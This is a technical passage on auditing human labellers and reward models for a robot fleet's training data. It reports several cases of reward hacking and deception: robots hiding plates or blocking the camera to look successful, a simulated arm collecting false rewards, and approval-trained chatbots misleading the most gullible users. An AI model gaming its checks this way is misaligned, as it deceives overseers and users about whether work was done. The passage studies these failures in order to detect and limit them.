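An auditor can also estimate teachers' accuracy without known answers, by comparing the teachers with each other. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) uses a standard procedure called expectation-maximisation. The program guesses each teacher's accuracy and uses the guesses to estimate which actions were right. It then uses those estimates to revise the accuracies, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

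With three teachers, simple arithmetic shows why agreement is informative. Define a teacher's edge as twice their accuracy minus one, so that an accuracy of 0.9 gives an edge of 0.8, and 0.6 gives 0.2. If two teachers make their errors independently, and are equally accurate on good and bad attempts, then

2 × (share of items on which they agree) − 1 = edge of one × edge of the other

The best teacher, Ana, should agree with each of the weaker ones, Ben and Cleo, on 58% of items, which makes the left-hand side 0.16. Ben and Cleo should agree with each other on 52%, which makes it 0.04. An auditor who sees only these rates can work backwards:

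Ana's edge = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8

This gives Ana's accuracy as 0.9 without anyone checking the answers. The method needs a lot of data because the auditor has to distinguish 52% agreement from the 50% expected by chance. Even with 2,500 items that both Ben and Cleo have labelled, the standard error is one percentage point.

The square root could also be −0.8. The same agreement rates would appear if all three teachers were usually wrong, so the auditor needs some seeded items or a reason to trust the majority.

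Collusion has a worse effect. If Cleo copies all of Ben's answers, the two agree on every item, and each still agrees with Ana on 58%. The same arithmetic then gives Ana, the best teacher, an accuracy of 0.58, barely better than chance, and gives the two poor teachers an accuracy of 1.

Seeded items can expose copying as well as inaccuracy. If Ben and Cleo are each wrong 40% of the time and work independently, they should both be wrong on about 16% of seeded items. If one copies the other, they will both be wrong on 40%. In that case, the auditor should count their two votes as one, which changes the odds in the earlier dispute from 4:1 to 6:1. Shared errors don't prove collusion, because a confusing instruction or missing camera evidence can mislead honest people in the same way.

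### Close choices and clear ones

A single accuracy figure treats every question as equally hard. In the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, the odds of a correct choice depend on the gap between the two scores. Rationality models also give each person a rationality parameter, β, which multiplies that gap:

odds of choosing the better recording = exp(β × gap between the scores) to 1

The table gives the probability that a person picks the better of two recordings.

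| β | Scores differ by 2 points | Scores differ by 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 60% |
| 1 | 88% | 55% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 12% | 45% |

A careful teacher who compares nearly identical recordings can look as unreliable as one who guesses, so an auditor should compare teachers on questions of similar difficulty.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model and estimates each teacher's β at the same time. A teacher with a β near zero has little influence on the reward model. A negative β reverses a teacher's preferences, so the model learns as if they had chosen the other option. The teachers don't need to label the same recordings, because one reward model has to fit all their answers.

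The method found the right ranking in all 200 simulated runs when three teachers were reliable and one gave reversed preferences, but it failed in all 200 when one was reliable and three were reversed. The program starts with the same reliability estimate for every teacher, so the larger group determines what it first learns, and it then lowers its estimate for anyone who disagrees. In a simulated sweeping task with one reversed teacher in four, the method reached about 85% success, while an ordinary method that weighted all teachers equally stayed near zero. All the teachers were simulated.

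Reversing labels makes less sense in an audit. Someone who is wrong on nearly every seeded item may have misread the instructions or confused two buttons, and the company can ask them. The program would also keep reversing the person's labels for a while after they corrected the mistake.

### Where one score per person fails

A single trust score for each person can mislead, because someone's advice may be wrong in some situations and useful in others, as Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) point out in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) includes a person's knowledge and exhaustion among the conditions that affect feedback. For example, a contractor who gives excellent feedback on handling mugs in the morning may be careless when judging how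 a robot handles knives at the end of a shift.

In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz estimate trust in a teacher's feedback separately for each action in each situation. Their example is a teacher who doesn't understand how far a robot's joints can bend, so gives bad advice only near the limits. They assume that the reward for the finished task is correct. For each action, the program finds the highest total reward of any attempt that included it, then scales that total from 0 (the worst seen) to 1 (the best). The result is the trust in a "good" label, and one minus the result is the trust in a "bad" label. The program keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and ignores the rest.

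Suppose totals have ranged from −100 to 80, and the best attempt that included a certain grasp scored 62. A "good" label for that grasp gets a trust of 162/180, or 0.9, and a "bad" label gets 0.1. With thresholds of 0.85 and 0.05, one of the team's settings, the program would keep the "good" label and ignore the "bad" one.

In simulation, the filter usually helped when feedback was wrong in most situations. When feedback was perfect, the filter often made two of the three learning methods worse, because it discarded or reversed correct labels. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also tested the filter on a robot arm that learned to grasp a cup, with feedback from an unreliable object detector instead of a person. Average results were better with the filter, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). A fleet could use the method only where it has a trustworthy measure of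 success that doesn't come from the teacher under review, such as the load on the wrist.

Scoring a teacher separately for each kind of situation takes more data than giving one overall score. Twenty seeded items spread over ten kinds of situation leave two for each, which is almost no evidence. A company could start from the teacher's overall score and adjust it for a kind of situation only as evidence accumulates.

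Reliability scores also have to change over time. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) describes estimates that a program updates as feedback arrives, at a speed the developer chooses. That speed matters most against an attacker who gives honest feedback until the system trusts the account.

Suppose an attacker in the invented fleet gives 200 correct answers and then 20 false ones, and the auditor checks them all. An estimate that counts every answer equally falls only from above 0.99 to 0.91. A running average that gives each new answer a weight of 5% falls to about 0.36, but it takes only 37 correct answers to bring it back above 0.9. The running average would also fluctuate more for honest people, because it depends mainly on the last few dozen answers.

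Neither score changes if the attacker lies only about items that nobody checks. A labeller who handles 250 recordings and falsifies the five that involve knives is still right 98% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues found that simulated teachers who lied at random in a quarter or half of cases ended up with trust near zero or slightly above it, but they did not test teachers who chose which items to lie about. A high score is therefore a poor reason to skip the second opinion on an item where someone could get hurt.

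### When disagreement is a preference

Scoring people by how often they agree with others may give low scores to those who want something different. Suppose 30 of the 200 households in the invented fleet want glasses on the lowest shelf because someone there uses a wheelchair, and the rest want them higher up. If the auditor treats the majority's choice as correct, all 30 households look unreliable. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing dissenters' labels could override valid preferences, which here would turn the 30 households' requests into votes for the high shelf. Metz and colleagues note that there may be no single true reward where people judge by taste, in which case "accuracy" has no clear meaning.

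One option is to score people only on questions of fact, such as whether the glass broke, because questions of preference, such as which shelf is best, may have no correct answer. This works in most cases, but some labels mix fact and preference. For example, an operator who marks an attempt as a failure because the robot was slow may be reporting a preference about speed. The company can separate the two by asking whether the robot completed the task, then asking separately whether the person liked how it did so.

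Repeating a question after a few weeks can distinguish a stable preference from carelessness. Someone who guesses between two options will give the same answer twice about half the time, while someone who picks their preferred option 90% of the time will repeat their answer about 82% of the time. But an attacker can also be consistent, and a group of colluding accounts can look like a minority with a shared taste. Adding factual questions with known answers helps, as does asking people for their reasons. Neither would expose an attacker who answers the factual questions honestly and invents a plausible reason.

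Hosseini and colleagues mention an earlier method, Crowd-PrefRL, that can identify minority viewpoints among users. In its tests, every user labelled every comparison, which would take a lot of labelling for a fleet.

Even a genuine preference may be bad training data for a policy that all 200 homes share. The company could include each household's preferences in the policy's input, so that one family's request for the low shelf changes only that family's robot. The company should still refuse some requests, such as an instruction to reach past people's hands to save time, because a visitor or a child at the sink has not agreed to the risk.

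## Checking the models that score a robot's attempts

People can't watch every attempt a large fleet makes, so some developers have a reward model score the recordings. An error in the reward model affects every robot that uses it, whereas a careless labeller affects only the recordings they handle. The policy can also learn to exploit the model's error.

*No Free Checker* compares about 150 ways of scoring robots by their availability, meaning how easily, early and often scores can be obtained, and their credibility, meaning how much a high score reveals about the task. The survey covers human judges, written rules, learned models and signals from inside the policy itself, and finds that credibility tends to fall as availability rises. Simulators are a partial exception, because a program can read the exact position of a simulated object. Policies trained on such checks have reached near-perfect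 success. In a real kitchen, a program can't read a mug's exact position this way, so developers usually turn to pretrained vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text.

### How a model scores a video

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, describe a typical procedure:

1. A program picks 16 frames from the recording.
2. It sends them to the vision-language model with a question, such as whether the robot has stacked the red block on the blue one.
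3. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program reads off the probability of "yes".
4. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the program labels the attempt a success.

In a 40-second attempt, 16 frames are about two and a half seconds apart. A robot in the invented fleet could knock a glass and steady it between two frames.

Other reward models score every frame. GVL has a general-purpose model estimate how complete the task is in each frame, and shuffles the frames so that the model can't base its estimates on their order. ReWind trains a smaller network on demonstrations to output the fraction of the video that has elapsed, or zero if the video has been artificially altered. All of these methods can give a failed attempt a high score.

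### When most reported successes are false

Suppose a reward model recognises 90% of successes and passes 10% of failures. The table shows what happens over 1,000 attempts.

| Robot's true success rate | True successes reported | False successes reported | False share of reported successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% |

The model scores 90% of attempts correctly in every row. When the robot rarely succeeds, the tenth of failures that the model mistakes for successes can outnumber the true successes. A reward model is therefore least trustworthy on new and difficult tasks, where a company most needs the robot to learn.

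If 5% of attempts succeed, recognising every true success would lower the share of passed attempts that were really failures only from 68% to 66%. Passing 1% of failures instead of 10% would lower that share to 17%. An auditor should therefore measure the two kinds of error separately, as with human labellers.

### How training makes rare mistakes common

Training changes the robot's behaviour, which the table treats as fixed. Suppose the invented fleet's robots have to clear dirty plates from the counter. They put the plates in the sink in 20% of attempts, hide them behind the toaster in 1% and visibly fail in the other 79%. The reward model passes 90% of the attempts that put the plates in the sink, all of those that hide them and none of the visible failures.

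If each new policy copies the accepted attempts in proportion to how often each kind occurs, hiding rises from 1% of attempts to about 5% in the first round, because the visible failures disappear. After that, the ratio of hiding to proper clearing grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each round, and hiding becomes more common than proper clearing in the 29th round. Reinforcement learning can reach that point much faster, because it searches for behaviour that scores well.

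In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm learned to collect false rewards. Its task was to fit a nut onto a peg, and its only reward came from a vision-language model, which often reported success while the arm was still picking up the nut. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose but the arm never completed the task, so a developer who watched only the reward curve would have thought training was going well.

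Whether training helps or harms can depend on what share of the accepted attempts are false at the start. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied this in simple simulated choices, with an automatic checker that accepted every correct answer and some wrong ones. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, training made the learner more accurate. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Those levels are specific to the simulation, but the false shares of 31% and 68% in the table are a good reason to check before training.

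Acceptance can rise while accuracy falls when a growing share of the accepted answers is wrong. If a checker accepts 50% of answers and a fifth of those are wrong, 40% of all answers are both correct and accepted. If acceptance rises to 80% but three-fifths of the accepted answers are wrong, that figure falls to 32%.

### Policies that mislead people

A policy can also learn to exploit human judges. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

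People preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so training reinforced whatever behaviour produced that look. The robot did not have to intend to deceive anyone. A kitchen robot could learn in the same way to stand between the camera and a leaning mug, which would mislead anyone judging the video.

Customers create a further risk, because some approve of almost anything and a policy may be able to recognise their homes. In experiments with chatbots, training on simulated users' approval produced models that misled the 2% of users who were easiest to mislead and behaved normally with everyone else. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training helped only partly. In one test, the chatbots began talking users out of wanting a booking instead of lying about having made one.

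If robots behave in the same way, an average over all 200 households would hide the problem. The company could compare what the robots do in lenient customers' homes with what they do in strict customers' homes. It could also wait until the next day to ask whether the robot succeeded, when a customer is more likely to have found the plates behind the toaster.

### Progress without quality

A reward model can track a task's progress accurately and still miss the damage a robot does along the way. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that this happens because developers train these models mostly on successful attempts. They tested ReWind, GVL and Dopamine, which is a vision-language model that its developers had trained further on robot videos. The test videos came from RoboArena, a project in which people run several policies on the same task and score each attempt from 0 to 100.

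Tian and colleagues checked whether three reward models ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as human scores did, using only pairs with different human scores. Guessing would be right half the time. The models were right in 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but in only 52–62% for using tools such as a whiteboard wiper. Accuracy on pouring and on turning objects fell in between.

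Two videos suggest why. In one, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In the other, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising during the spill. A common test for reward models checks whether scores rise over time in expert videos. A model can do well on that test while missing both failures.

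Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failures. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks but did not improve it on the hardest ones. Adding a score for each moment of the failure videos improved accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. To get these scores, the team had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that matched the human evaluator's ranking of the pair.

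The examples came from the same kinds of task as the test videos, so the gains might be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. The models lack information such as sound and contact force, but this can't fully explain their errors, because people judged these attempts correctly without measuring either. Companies that run robot fleets should keep the failed attempts from each round, because they need that data to test and improve their reward models.

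### The cost of a stricter model

Gumbsch and colleagues' method, Demo2Reward, makes a reward model stricter by rewording its question. The program cuts a few successful demonstrations into clips that all start at the beginning and end at different moments. A second vision-language model receives the current wording and some clips that the reward model scored wrongly, and suggests a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it raises this total:

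share of incomplete clips rejected + 0.01 × share of complete clips recognised

Because the weight is small, a false success lowers the score much more than a missed one. A question that always gets the answer "no" would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the team ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

In a simulated task where a robot moves a can, the model passed 26.1% of incomplete clips and every complete one when given the original wording. With the new wording, it passed no incomplete clips but only 68.8% of the complete ones. These figures come from the three demonstrations used to choose the wording. All the incomplete clips were the beginnings of successful attempts, so the results show that the new wording stopped the model from reporting success too early, but not that the model would reject a can in the wrong place.

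Policies trained with the new wordings had success rates up to 40% higher in simulation. On a real robot that put a lid on a pot, a policy trained this way did about as well as one trained with a hand-built success check. Some wordings were strange, and one described a blue stick as red. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that a wording may fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the visual conditions change.

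A stricter model can also make a remaining loophole worse, because the robot gets less credit for doing the job properly and the same credit for cheating. If the reward model in the plate example recognised 68.8% of proper clearing instead of 90% and still passed every hidden plate, hiding would become the more common behaviour in the ninth round instead of the 29th.

Guo and colleagues compared their reward model's answers with their own labels on 40 recordings. When they used its direct yes-or-no answers, the model classed 15 of the 22 successes and eight of the 18 failures as successes, so about a third of the reported successes were false. They then counted an attempt as a success only if the model's probability for "yes" was above 0.8, and found that this substantially reduced false successes.

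Forty recordings are too few to establish an error rate precisely. An observed error rate of 8 in 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 69%. Even a threshold that passed none of the 18 failures could have a true error rate of up to 15%. The number 0.8 comes from one model's output and is not the chance that the robot succeeded, so another company would have to find its own threshold using recordings with known outcomes.

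Guo and colleagues used the reward model to filter videos from a world model, a network that predicts what a camera would record if the robot carried out given commands. The world model was also biased toward success. After training on expert demonstrations, it showed the robot succeeding in 11 of 20 clips in which the real robot had failed. Adding the robot's own attempts, including failures, to the training data cut that to 1 in 20.

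With both changes, average success on five real tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8% in two rounds, compared with 75.2% for training only on successful real attempts. An imperfect reward model can therefore be useful, at least when it only filters generated attempts and people label the real ones.

### Training a second model to catch overestimates

Raising a threshold treats all high scores alike. *Trusting Imagined Futures* describes a separate auditor that estimates which high scores are wrong. The study started with 8,000 situations from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In each situation, the simulator ran four short series of commands and a world model generated an imagined video for each series, giving 32,000 pairs of imagined and executed attempts. Each attempt lasted at most 0.4 seconds (eight commands at 20 per second).

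For each executed attempt, a program calculated five scores between 0 and 1 from the simulator's records. They measured progress (P), whether the robot was working on the right object and goal (G), quality of handling (M), steadiness (E) and safety (S). It combined them as follows:

quality = (0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E) × (0.35 + 0.65S)

If the first four scores are all 0.8 and safety is perfect, the quality is 0.8. If safety falls to 0.2, the formula gives 0.38, but the attempt gets 0.339 because quality is capped at that value when safety is below 0.34. Another cap applies when neither progress nor goal correctness is high.

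The team trained a reward model to predict this quality from the imagined video, the instruction and the commands. They then froze it and compared its predictions with the executed results on separate data. An attempt counted as overestimated if it met all three conditions:

- The predicted quality was at least 0.58.
- The executed quality was at most 0.42.
- The prediction was too high by at least 0.20.

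The auditor is a small network with about 25,000 adjustable numbers, trained to estimate the risk that an attempt meets this definition. Its inputs are the reward model's overall prediction, its predictions for the five scores, measures of its uncertainty and 20 measurements of the imagined video, such as brightness, blur and change between frames. The auditor doesn't receive the executed result. It can only detect patterns that accompanied overestimates in its training data, so it may miss new kinds of error.

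The team used the auditor to choose training data for OpenVLA, an existing vision-language-action model. Each starting situation had one existing recording and four alternatives. The program took the attempt with the highest predicted quality and used it in place of the existing recording only if:

predicted quality − predicted quality of the existing recording > 0.15, and risk ≤ 0.50

In the real-robot case where the higher-rated attempt hit an obstacle, that attempt had a predicted quality of 0.83, against 0.62 for the original. The advantage of 0.21 was large enough to replace the original, but the risk of 0.72 was too high, so the program kept the original. The policy then learned from movements the robot had executed, so a wrong choice could teach it a poor movement, but only one the robot had made.

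### How much the auditor helped

The team trained OpenVLA on 800 recordings chosen in different ways. Each figure is the average success rate over 40 simulated tasks and three training runs.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 69.00% |
| Existing recordings | 73.25% |
| Highest predicted quality | 74.23% |
| Highest predicted quality, with an advantage above 0.15 | 74.78% |
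| The same, with a risk of at most 0.50 | 76.25% |

The full method did 3.00 percentage points better than the existing recordings, and adding the auditor accounted for 1.47 of those points. But the auditor also reduced the number of replaced recordings from 348 to 230. When the team chose the 230 replacements with the largest predicted advantages, without the auditor, success reached 75.55%. About half of the 1.47 points may therefore come from being more selective.

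Logistic regression, a standard statistical model of the risk, reached 75.65% with the same number of replacements. The auditor beat it by 0.60 points, or 12 more successes in 2,000 attempts. The auditor led in all three training runs, by 14, 13 and nine successes. However, each method used the same chosen recordings in every run, so the runs don't show how much the results would vary with a different choice.

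The gain was also uneven. Success rose by 5.73 points on long tasks compared with the existing recordings, but fell by 1.00 point on a group of tasks with varied goals.

In a test on 384 other situations, 53.2% of the replacements that passed the audit were still worse than the recordings they replaced, compared with 70.6% when the program always took the highest predicted quality. Average quality improved anyway, because the good replacements gained more than the bad ones lost. Average quality was almost the same with the audit (0.4602) as without it (0.4603), but with the audit the program made only 111 replacements instead of 310.

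The auditor was better at finding serious overestimates. Of the 310 highest-rated alternatives in this test, 23 met the team's definition of a serious overestimate. The 62 with the highest estimated risk included 14 of them, and the 62 with the lowest included one. Someone with time to review only 62 would do well to start with those at highest estimated risk.

A gain of three points for the same amount of training is useful, but the team retrained only one policy, on one set of simulated tasks. A company would also need a substitute for the simulator's exact records of contact and position, and might have to retrain the auditor whenever it changed the reward model or policy. One advantage a fleet has over this experiment is real video. The reward model found the best of five attempts 50.5% of the time when the team trained and tested it on recorded videos, compared with 33.1% for imagined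 ones.

### Why the training record is not enough

The auditor in *Trusting Imagined Futures* relies on the executed results, which do not come from the reward model. Moya and colleagues prove that a guarantee requires some information from outside the reward model. Their argument resembles Everitt and colleagues' proof about corrupted rewards, but it concerns a checker that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones.

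The checker's scores, and therefore the training records, are the same whether or not some accepted attempts are wrong. A monitor that uses only these records will raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

Even if we know that some accepted attempts are wrong, we can't tell which ones from the checker's scores alone. Suppose the checker accepts both hiding the plates and putting them in the sink. If the customer wants the plates in the sink, training should discourage hiding them. But the checker could give the same scores if the customer wanted the plates out of sight and the sink left empty, and then the same training would remove correct behaviour. So no method that uses only the checker's feedback can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct behaviour. Some methods may still work in practice, but only because an assumption about what is correct happens to be true.

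Audits can break this deadlock by supplying the correct label for some accepted answers. Moya and colleagues calculate which change to the policy would make the known errors less likely, then remove the part of that change that would alter the checker's acceptance rate. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of all answers, and 40% of all answers are accepted and correct while 20% are accepted and wrong. If the accepted wrong answers fall to 10% and the acceptance rate stays at 60%, the accepted correct answers must rise to 50%.

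The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The audits must cover every kind of wrong answer that the policy gives and the checker accepts, and the correction must be stronger than the pressure toward errors. The checker also must not reject correct answers, and Demo2Reward's stricter wording clearly fails this condition.

Moya and colleagues tried the method on a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the team audited every accepted answer during training, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of them gave 95.2%.

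The small sample may have been enough partly because the model kept making the same mistake, copying the hint. A robot's mistakes are likely to be more varied. If the invented fleet's reward model labeled 3,000 attempts a week as successes, checking a quarter of them at two minutes each would take 25 hours.

### Checking a reward model in use

Reward models usually come with an agreement rate, the share of recordings on which the model and human labellers agree. The survey *No Free Checker* warns that this rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of recordings, the labellers' own error rate and the kind of video. In one evaluation it describes, a reward model's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between generated and recorded videos of the same tasks. The survey also found no shared test of how easily a policy can exploit different learned reward models for robots, so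 a company can't look up the safest one.

An auditor could estimate the error rates of the invented fleet's reward model each week. Suppose the model labels 3,000 attempts as successes and 2,000 as failures. The auditor spends about eight hours checking a random 150 of the successes and 100 of the failures against other evidence, such as the wrist load or a second camera. If 15 of the successes and five of the failures are wrongly labelled, the week probably contains about 300 false successes and 1,900 correctly labelled failures. The model is then labelling about 300 of 2,200 true failures, or 14%, as successes.

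The 14% of failures that the reward model passed is more informative than the 10% of reported successes that turned out to be false. The 10% would rise if the robots moved to harder tasks, even if the reward model worked as well as before. If the reward model passes a larger share of failures after an update, the policy may have learned to exploit a flaw in it. The sample has to be random, because reviewing only suspicious recordings would exaggerate the error rate and miss failures that look normal.

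*No Free Checker* recommends comparing the gain on the reward model used in training with the gain on other models that the policy was not trained on:

confirmed share of the gain = gain on the other models / gain on the training model

If the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 on the training model but only from 0.50 to 0.56 on the others, the gain on the others is a fifth as large. This comparison works only if the other models have different weaknesses from the training model. Tian and colleagues' three reward models all gave high scores when the lid hit the bowl, so comparing their scores would not have revealed the mistake.

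The company also has to repeat these checks after every policy update. A statistical guarantee based on old recordings holds only if new ones resemble them, but training changes what the robots do and tends to favour the attempts that the reward model overrates. A threshold that passed 1% of failures last month may therefore pass a much higher share after an update.

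## Finding the items that move the policy most, and limiting their effect

An auditor with limited hours should start with the items that would change the robot's behaviour most. One false label among thousands about the same chore may change nothing, but six about a hand over the rack could reverse what the robot does in that situation. Reviewers will still miss some bad items, so the developer also needs training methods that limit how much a small number of items can change the policy.

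### What influence means

An item's influence is the change in a policy's expected return, its average return over many attempts, when the policy is retrained with that item given slightly more weight. The change is divided by the amount of weight added.

Suppose the invented fleet's policy were a single number, the height above the rack at which the gripper releases a mug. Training sets it to the average of ten demonstrations. Nine operators release the mug at 2 cm and one at 12 cm, so the robot learns to release it at 3 cm. If each extra centimetre lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points, removing the high demonstration would reduce the height to 2 cm and raise the success rate by 5 points.

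A real policy has millions or billions of numbers, and retraining it once for every item would cost far too much. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining:

influence of item z = −∇J(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

- θ is the list of the policy's trained numbers, or weights.
- ℓ(z; θ) is the training loss on item z, a measure of how badly the policy reproduces that item. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, lists how fast the loss would rise with each weight.
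- H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how firmly the whole dataset holds the weights in place, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- J(θ) is the expected return, and ∇J lists how fast it would rise with each weight. The ᵀ means that the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

The factor −H⁻¹∇ℓ describes how the weights move when the item counts more, and ∇J converts that movement into a change in return. Dividing the influence by n and reversing the sign estimates the effect of removing one of n items.

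The mug example has only one weight, and its loss is half the squared error, so H is 1. At 3 cm, the gradient for the high demonstration is 3 − 12 = −9. The slope of success is −5 points per centimetre, so the influence is −(−5) × 1 × (−9) = −45. Removing the demonstration should raise success by about 45/10, or 4.5 points, close to the true 5.

The formula, which *TUCO* (2026) applies to simulated demonstrations, requires a twice-differentiable loss and an invertible Hessian. Large networks meet these conditions only roughly, so the scores are safer for ranking items than for predicting exact gains.

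### From a demonstration to the robot's success

A developer can't calculate ∇J directly, because the return depends on friction, the shape of the mug and whatever else happens in the kitchen. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from test attempts. The probability of an attempt is the product of the policy's probability of choosing each action and the world's probability of responding as it did. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the unknown physics drops out of the gradient.

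What remains is a calculation over individual actions. For every pair of a demonstrated action and a tested action, the program estimates how much more likely the tested action would become if the demonstrated one counted more. Agia and colleagues call this the action influence. They then combine the pairs:

influence of a demonstration = average over test attempts of (R / T) × (sum of its action influences)

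R is 1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failure, and T is the number of steps. Suppose a demonstration's action influences add up to 2 in the successful one of two test attempts and 6 in the failed one. Leaving T aside, the demonstration's score is (2 − 6)/2 = −2, because it mostly encourages the actions taken in the failed one.

The team tested this on a real robot arm with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task. They used 25 attempts to compute the scores and another 25 to test each retrained policy. One task was to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up. The team then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked, and the original policy failed every time. Policies retrained on data selected with CUPID succeeded in 84–88% of attempts.

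In another task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, either sideways or upward, depending on whether another book lay on top. Sideways pulls appeared more often against a white background, so the policy had partly learned to react to the background. CUPID identified the demonstrations responsible for this, and success rose from 44% to 84% (from 11 to 21 of 25 attempts). On a knot-tying task with demonstrations of mixed quality, success improved by 38% on average.

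Results in simulation depended on the task. On a two-armed task, a variant of the method that also scored the demonstrations' consistency selected less than a third of the 300 demonstrations, and a policy trained on them beat the standard version of the same kind of policy. A simple lifting task needed only about 15% of the data. But on a task of fitting a square nut over a peg, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. An auditor who deletes a fixed share of low-scoring items every week would therefore sometimes make the policy worse.

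The same consistency score made results worse on the bin task. Demonstrations of picking up the bin varied more from one to the next, so they scored poorly, even though they were the ones that still worked.

### Scaling up to large policies

CUPID used small policies. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to a vision-language-action model with billions of weights. It compresses each gradient layer by layer and keeps only the main directions of the Hessian. For 2,500 simulated demonstrations of 50 tasks, this cut the computation time on a data-centre chip from 8,054.6 hours to 25.7.

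Xu and colleagues then trained a policy on 720 demonstrations of six real tasks. It succeeded in 60% of attempts when trained on all the data and 68% when trained on the two-thirds that ATHENA chose. That is 12 more successes in 150 attempts, which could be chance. Removing a random third instead cut success to 50%. This larger gap between ATHENA's selection and a random one is stronger evidence that ATHENA can identify demonstrations the policy doesn't need.

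The simulated demonstrations lasted 9.34 hours in total. If each of the invented fleet's 10,000 weekly items held two minutes of recording, and computing time grew in proportion to recording length, scoring them all would take more than 900 chip-hours a week, several times what a RECAP training round typically uses. The company could score only certain tasks, or use a smaller policy to do the scoring. Agia and colleagues found that data chosen with small policies also improved a large one on two tasks, probably because a clumsy demonstration is bad for any policy.

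### Alternatives to influence functions

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method, Demo-SCORE. The developer trains a policy on all the demonstrations, saves several versions during training and runs each on the robot. A small network learns to tell whether a moment came from a successful or a failed attempt. The program applies this network to the original demonstrations and discards those that look too much like failures. It picks the network that best classifies attempts from the last saved version, to avoid one that recognises only a single version's mistakes.

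Demo-SCORE raised success rates on four real tasks by 15 to 40 percentage points. In one task, it discarded demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above, a method that worked for people but not for the robot. In simulation, it raised the success rate from 79.9% to 92.0% using 80 test attempts, and to 94.4% using 400.

Demo-SCORE needs both successes and failures, so Agia and colleagues could not use it on the bin task, where every attempt failed. It also relies on resemblance, which can point to the wrong cause. In their bookshelf test, it seemed to attribute failure to the stacked book instead of the white background.

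*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) scores training items without any robot attempts. It sets aside a few demonstrations of the target task and estimates how much each training item helps the policy predict the actions in them. One version trains many policies on random subsets of the data and fits a linear model of how each item affects the result. Another version, for larger policies, differentiates through the training process, which takes several times as much compute as an ordinary training run. Across 50 simulated tasks, the first version beat the best earlier method by 10%.

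| Method | Robot attempts | Extra computing | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID | 25–100 in the tests, and all can be failures | About as much as training the policy | None |
| Demo-SCORE | 80–400 in the tests, with both successes and failures | A small network | None |
| DataMIL | None | Many training runs, or several times the cost of one | A set for each target task |

A fleet already has plenty of attempts, which favours the first two methods. But both depend on success labels, which the auditor may doubt. If someone has marked failures as successes, CUPID will give R the wrong sign and rate the items that caused the failures as useful. The test attempts therefore need labels from the trusted set or from independent evidence such as the load on the wrist. DataMIL is similarly vulnerable through its held-out set, where false demonstrations would make similar ones in the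 training data look useful.

### Why a high score is only a reason to look

The sliding demonstrations in the bin task accurately recorded successful attempts, but their influence became very harmful when the bin changed. *No Free Checker* therefore treats a demonstration's training value and the robot's success as separate claims.

Tampered items are also likely to be a small minority of those with extreme scores. Suppose ten of the invented fleet's 10,000 items are planted, and a scoring method places eight of them among the 200 most extreme. Even with this excellent result, 192 of the 200 would be honest. Reviewing all 200 would take under seven hours, whereas deleting them would discard 24 honest items for every planted one.

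A reviewer may not see the problem in the video. Dass and colleagues found that their best and worst items typically looked alike, often showing the same robot or coming from the same dataset. They suggest that similar scenes can come with very different actions. The reviewer should therefore compare the actions as well as the images, and check where each item came from.

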